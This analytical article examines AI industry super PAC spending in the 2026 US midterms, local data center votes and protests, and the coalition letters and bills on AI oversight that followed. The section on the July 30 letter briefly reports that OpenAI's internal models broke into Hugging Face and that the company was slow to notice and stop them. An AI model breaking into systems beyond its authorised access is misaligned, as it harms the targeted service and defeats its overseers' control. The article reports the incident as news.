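Most of the campaign money came through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million, including money for and against regulation, on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

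Leading the Future was the largest network. Much like the Trump administration, it favors light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. NOTUS (2026) reports that other early donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity, and that the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The network supports Republicans through a committee called American Mission and Democrats through one called Think Big.

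Its main opponent was Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and also has a committee for each party. Anthropic is a major backer, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on the condition that none of it go toward elections. That gift may still free other donors' money for campaigns.

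In July the nonprofit, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic's money probably paid for some of it, directly or indirectly, which is awkward for the coalition behind the May letter because its members say they distrust the AI companies. Carson, whose ARI commissioned the Morning Consult poll, also speaks for Public First Action. ARI is one of the main sources of polling on Republican opinion, so that polling has close ties to a campaign to change Republican views.

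The Future of Life Institute ran its own advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human". Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, says the campaign would spend up to $8 million and was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina by March.

### The primaries

A Republican primary is a better test of Kremer's claim than a general election, because Republican voters choose between Republican candidates. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that candidates backed by Leading the Future won two Republican primaries in Texas and one in North Carolina on the first night of the season in March. The group had spent $500,000 on one of the Texans, Jessica Steinmann. It later promised $1.5 million for three more Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News.

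By one tally, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed won their primaries and only one had lost. In 11 races, Public First's candidates had won everywhere but New York. The tally appears in an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Such records are weak evidence that a group's money changed results, because a group that gives a little to many likely winners will have a good record either way. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, could claim a success rate of about 92%. The candidates it backed won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

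Still, the Republican primaries were partly bad news for the signatories. Industry money did not stop these candidates from winning, and many of the voters who chose them presumably told pollsters that they wanted AI guardrails. Those voters may not have known who paid for the ads, or they may have cared more about Trump's endorsement. Trump endorsed Steinmann and two of the three candidates in the later group.

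The most expensive contest was between Democrats. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in June in the 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote and then pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores, according to Fortune (2026).

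Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had targeted, but the winner held similar views on AI regulation, so voters in the district did not have to choose between regulation and none. Other politicians may have learned that writing an AI law can bring $8 million in attack ads or $15 million in help.

### The November results

Both networks were much less active by the fall. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance observers told him that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Leading the Future may also have had less reason to be active by then. The primary usually decides who wins a safe seat, so a group that wants friendly legislators can do most of its work by summer.

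The general election races below include the one that drew the most AI industry money and several others that were competitive. The figures are from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The Montana and North Carolina vote shares are from incomplete counts.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data center PAC: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
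| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
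| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But Public First had also supported Republicans who lost, and its candidate in Florida lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Of the seven Republicans in the table, only Ricketts won.

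The obvious explanation is that 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. In May, Fox had found that only 39% of voters approved of Trump's performance and 24% of his handling of inflation. Republicans lost Senate races in four of the five states where the Future of Life Institute had run its ads. But White lists Republican Senate losses even in Texas and Kansas, where the institute had not run them, so the ads are an unlikely explanation.

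AI may have made a difference in South Carolina. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and criticized her for having the industry's support. Chow also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in some key races. Measuring the effect would require comparing these races with similar ones where AI was not an issue, or finding voters who say it changed their choice.

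The results therefore do not show whether voters want the government to approve AI models. No ballot asked the question, and a voter who rejected Graham could have been thinking about electricity prices, Trump or the cost of groceries. The results do show that the industry's money could not reliably protect a friendly candidate, which might embolden a Republican who already favors a mandatory system. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million to spend at the end of the cycle.

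### The votes on data centers

Voters gave a much clearer answer on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On November 3 they voted against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. The measures were in ten states and would restrict construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

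These votes are better evidence than a poll, because people had to turn up and the outcome had consequences. They may also explain why Kremer's group had begun organizing data center protests. But opposition was probably already strong in the places that held such votes. In Annenberg's national poll, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them, a large margin but far less than 40 to 1.

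Opponents of data centers complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A federal approval office would help with none of these, because approving a model does not change how much electricity it needs.

Some of the opposition seems to be about AI itself. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a local ban on new data centers and data centers with no AI-specific rules, 49% of Republicans chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 29% when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety and security standards, with possible retraining for workers. That option included no promises about water or power. Those Republicans may have been more worried about unregulated AI than about the buildings, or they may have preferred the answer that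 sounded like a compromise.

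## What the signatories did after May 2026

After Trump signed an order without an approval requirement, the signatories took different approaches. Humans First organized protests against data centers. Brendan Steinhauser and the Future of Life Institute kept pressing Washington about frontier models, mostly alongside progressive groups. Steve Bannon joined an event with Bernie Sanders. Parts of the coalition asked for testing, audits and binding standards in two later letters, neither of which used the words "government approval".

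### The July day of protest

On June 18, Humans First announced a "Nationwide Day of Protest" for July 18, with rallies planned in at least 13 places in five states. Amy Kremer compared the anger over data centers to the Tea Party in 2009, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) reported 142 protests in 42 states a month later. Texas had the most, with 18.

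The crowds were small. About a dozen people protested in Atlanta, another dozen in Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in California's Imperial County, where it was above 100 degrees. In *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, Steidler counted 12 to 15 at the peak in Charles Town, West Virginia. He opposes the protesters' cause and thinks the neighboring county in Virginia has room for many more data centers, but his count is in line with Reuters'. Transformer found more than 30 protesters in Kenilworth, New Jersey, who continued despite wildfire smoke and flooding.

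Those five protests averaged about 24 people. If they were typical, which nobody knows, about 3,400 people took part nationwide. By Mike Davis's count, a similar number of *War Room* listeners, 3,000, contacted their senators in 2025 about the moratorium on state AI laws. Unlike the protesters, the listeners were trying to influence a single decision, a vote the next morning.

#### What Humans First wanted and what the protesters wanted

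Humans First is more moderate about data centers than its later use of the word "revolt" in its campaign suggests. On its web page *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, the group calls itself "pro-innovation" and writes, "We do not support a national data center moratorium." It defends each community's right to demand transparency, a fair deal and protection of local resources. Kremer told Reuters that she also opposes moratoriums like the one New York adopted, and some local organizers agreed with her.

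Protesters in Kenilworth wanted more, and Transformer described their goal as "stop data center development, now". Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, suggested that the "high elites" put their data center on Jeffrey Epstein's island.

The two positions are partly compatible, since someone can oppose one building without wanting a national ban. But if every town refused a developer, the effect on that developer would be much the same as a ban.

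The protesters had more in common with the group in their demands than in their motives. Many were worried about water or their own town, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Spaziani learned from a journalist that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. Eva Cardona, who organized the protest in Tyler, had concerns closer to those in the May letter. She told Reuters that "unregulated AI" had alarmed her.

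Humans First links data centers to the dangers of AI by listing seven risks on its data center page, from mass surveillance to existential risk. It says companies are training the systems behind these risks "in facilities your community didn't agree to host". Blocking a data center might slow a developer that could not build elsewhere, but it would not let anyone decide whether a finished model is safe to release.

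### The September bus tour

The group's "AI Data Center Revolt" bus left Texas on September 12. It reached Brigham City, Utah, its 29th stop, on September 30, according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*.

The tour put Kremer, a Georgia member of the Republican National Committee, in open conflict with Trump shortly before the midterms. Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to make things harder for Republican candidates caught between Trump's support for data centers and voters' dislike of them.

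In Brigham City, however, the message was mild. Kylie Kremer, a senior adviser to the group, said it had nothing against AI or technology and was "not even anti-data center". She wanted residents to have a say before anyone built one. Paul Palandjian, whose company O'Leary Digital is behind the local project, replied that public sentiment matters and that he had said so himself. He also complained that misinformation had led to threats against ranchers and county commissioners.

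A company can agree to that request and still build its data center. In May, by contrast, Humans First had asked for government approval of frontier AI models, which neither the White House nor most developers would accept.

By October, Amy Kremer was also calling for "guardrails" to protect children from chatbots and stop AI from displacing American workers, D'Abrosca (2026) reports in *MAGA mom's dire warning over tech guardrails*. These were her own reasons for joining the cause. But "guardrails" can mean anything from a parental consent form to a federal veto, so a politician can agree with her without promising much.

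### The July 30 letter on the Hugging Face break-in

Steinhauser continued to focus on frontier models. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, he and Brad Carson were the first two signatories of a letter to Trump that ARI (2026) published. They called the incident a warning shot and asked the administration to investigate it with help from independent auditors.

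The investigators would find out how the breach happened, whether the safeguards and reporting had been adequate, and how to prevent another one. The signers hoped the findings would lead to further executive action on three things:

- rules that make companies disclose what their internal models can do, how they test them and what goes wrong;
- "meaningful pre-deployment evaluation";
- government oversight of releases that pose serious risks to the public, infrastructure or national security.

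The third item is the closest to the May letter, but an official could oversee a release by reading a report, without having to approve it. However, the July letter clearly covers models still inside a company, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face were, while the May letter may not.

The July letter was also gentler toward OpenAI. Humans First had written that the public cannot trust AI companies to police themselves, while the July signers credited OpenAI with reporting the incident "diligently". That was generous, since the company had taken a long time to understand what its own staff had noticed, though much of this was not yet public on July 30.

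Among the May signatories named in the press, only Steinhauser signed again. The Future of Life Institute's signatory was Hamza Chaudhry, its national security lead, rather than Jason Van Beek. Most of the other signatories came from AI safety organizations or from progressive and consumer groups such as Public Citizen and Demand Progress. Kremer and Bannon did not sign, nor did any pastor.

### Trump's answers in September

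In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Trump Shrugs Off Warnings That AI Could Cause Human Extinction* (Gil, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, a personal estimate that nobody can check. It also describes a later petition in which more than 1,300 AI workers asked the government to slow the technology down.

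On September 9 a reporter asked Trump whether there were guardrails in case AI turned against humanity. "It's going to be fine," he said. "We'll always have something to stop them." He described it as "a little gear".

A company can switch off a model on its own servers if it notices the problem in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July, but nobody can switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public.

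The next day another reporter asked Trump whether he shared the researchers' concerns. "No, I don't have any," he answered. He was worried about losing to China, which he thought America led by about a year. That is longer than David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months, and it weakens the argument that review is too slow, since 30 days is only about a twelfth of a year.

Senator Ted Cruz took a similar position, telling *Politico* that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. He said AI needs "rules and guardrails", but thought slowing it down was impossible.

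*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that later in the month Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and points out that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounded more cautious. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration cast effective altruists, whom it blamed for the worry about AI, as the enemy. This was bad for Humans First, because its opponents had spent the summer calling it an effective altruist project.

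Yet on September 29 the Trump administration announced the voluntary accord with six companies, which included independent audits. Trump seems to have been willing to let companies promise precautions as long as he didn't have to agree that the danger was real or force anyone to act on it.

### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15 the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly". According to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026), the announced speakers included Coxon, Sanders, Bannon, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the head of a teachers' union, the archbishop of San Francisco and two Hollywood actors. Kremer apparently went too, since Fox News ran a photograph labeled as from the assembly with its October article about her.

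The Future of Life Institute had laid the groundwork earlier in the year with its Pro-Human declaration. The institute's list of backers includes the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. Michael Toscano used the declaration to accuse Silicon Valley and the federal government together of trying to "supplant the human person". The May letter, which he also signed, contained no criticism of Trump's government.

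Bannon told Curi that "the Oligarchs" were finally having to admit they had lied about the dangers of "acceleration with zero guardrails". He had some reason to feel vindicated, because several of the most powerful people in AI had endorsed slower development the weekend before. They gave up very little by doing so, since no law required them to slow down.

The speakers agreed that Washington should do more, but they wanted different things. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union wanted politicians to treat safety as equal in importance to innovation, and pointed to an agreement with Microsoft on student data. *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, 2026) summed up the common ground as more oversight, which would cover the May letter's request and many weaker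 ones.

### The September 16 letter to the Senate

A day later, 20 organizations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a more precise set of demands, published by ARI (2026). They wanted the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" for advanced AI and to require independent audits. They also asked Congress to let states pass stronger rules than the federal ones.

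Three of the organizations employ people who had signed in May: Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, Van Beek's Future of Life Institute and Toscano's Institute for Family Studies. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had incubated Humans First, also signed, but Humans First did not. The remaining signers were mainly AI safety, consumer and progressive groups, including Common Cause and Consumer Reports.

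A binding standard could do much of what approval does. If the law required that models not help a novice build a biological weapon, releasing one that did would be illegal whether or not an official had reviewed it first. But companies could release models without waiting for approval, and the government would have to catch violations afterward, unless Congress also required a check before release.

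In other ways the September signers asked for more than Humans First had. They wanted rules for models that a company uses only internally, and they described the rest of their list as a minimum. They also addressed their request to Congress, which would make any resulting rules harder for a later president to cancel.

### The October platform

In mid-October Humans First published its "America First AI Policy". The group had been using that phrase since at least June, and had just used it on the bus tour around the country. Gold put the proposals for export controls and visa restrictions in her headline.

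Export controls follow naturally from the May letter's complaint that companies were offering their best models to countries with different values. An export license is a kind of government approval, but it covers only foreign customers, so an American could still buy a model that no one in government had tested.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because the June order against Anthropic also cut off Americans. People who want officials to be able to stop a release could conclude from that episode that export controls are the only tool that has worked, even if their legal basis is shaky.

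Visa restrictions are further from the original request. Their most direct effect on AI would be on the foreign researchers and engineers whom American companies employ. Tighter rules might reduce the risk of spying and would please voters who think immigrants take technology jobs, but they would not show whether a model can attack a power grid. They could even make models less safe if they kept out people who would have tested them.

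Neither measure restates the May demand in its original form or makes it more precise. Proposing them does not mean that Humans First dropped approval, because a group can want all three. But the group's emphasis shifted from a veto over dangerous models, which had set it against the White House in May, to restrictions on foreigners in October. Trump's supporters already liked such restrictions, and his administration had already used them.

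### The bills in Congress

Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). A bill's relevance to the May letter depends on whether it requires evaluation, whether it lets anyone block a release, and whether it overrides state law.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act probably comes closest to what the signatories wanted. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, eight months before the letter. The Energy Department would run a testing program, and developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them or face fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill would still let a developer that cooperated fully release its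 model after a terrible result. The bill has no clause overriding state AI laws.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, came out in early June, which Khan says was the same week as Trump's order and OpenAI's blueprint. It would require outside audits of frontier companies but give no one the power to block a release. It therefore reasonably addresses the September letter's request for audits, but not the May letter's request for approval.

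The House has already passed one relevant bill, the January measure extending export law to remote access. Commerce could use it to deny foreign customers access, which would give the October platform's export controls a firmer legal basis. The bill would not require evaluations, give officials direct power over releases to Americans, or change state AI laws.

State law complicates the bargaining. In a December 2025 order, Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that overrides conflicting state ones, so a bill that protects strong state rules would have trouble getting his signature. OpenAI's blueprint proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The September signers warned senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Garcia worried about a similar deal, telling Curi that parents would not accept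 "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good one on children's online safety.

A federal law that required audits but gave the government no veto and banned state rules could be worse for the signatories than no law. Illinois already requires annual audits, and the ban would stop any state from going further.

Bills that do not pass by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

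### Whether working with the left helped

Kremer attributed the split in April to political differences. "They don't like Donald Trump, and there's no way I wanted Kamala Harris," she told Transformer. Three months later, her group was working with the left again, but less formally. Reuters found that a left-leaning activist had helped lead the Imperial County protest, and Steidler saw a demonstrator in a T-shirt supporting a Democratic candidate. Some progressives were also uneasy and wrote to ask Spaziani whether Humans First supported things they vehemently opposed.

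On July 23, the day after Kremer met lawmakers on Capitol Hill, Fox News published *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (Schmad, 2026), which reported that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists. The Daily Wire had already pointed out that the person who ran the group's outreach to the left had worked to turn out voters for Harris. These reports damaged Humans First because its main asset was its credibility with Trump's base.

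It is harder to show that the damage kept the signatories from winning any policy. The White House had ruled out mandatory approval by May 8, when Humans First was formally conservative and had not yet sent its letter. The April split did little to protect the group either. Kremer gave up the advantages of an open alliance but still received most of the abuse that one would have drawn. According to Transformer, the rebranding may have inflamed the group's conservative critics, and the turn to data centers made things worse.

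The people who worked openly with the left did somewhat better. They did not get binding rules, but Steinhauser and Toscano's organizations helped present a detailed request to the Senate. Enough consumer and civic groups supported it that nobody could dismiss it as a MAGA quarrel. The September accord then included independent audits, which the July and September letters had both requested. The letters may not have influenced this, since the break-ins were reason enough and the companies' own leaders were calling for caution.

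The alliance will probably be more useful in 2027. A bill will need Democratic votes to pass. If Trump vetoes it, overriding him will take two thirds of each chamber, which Democrats can't reach without a good number of Republicans. Public Citizen has little hope of persuading those Republicans, but Bannon, Kremer and a few dozen pastors might have a chance if Republican voters still believe the signatories speak for them.
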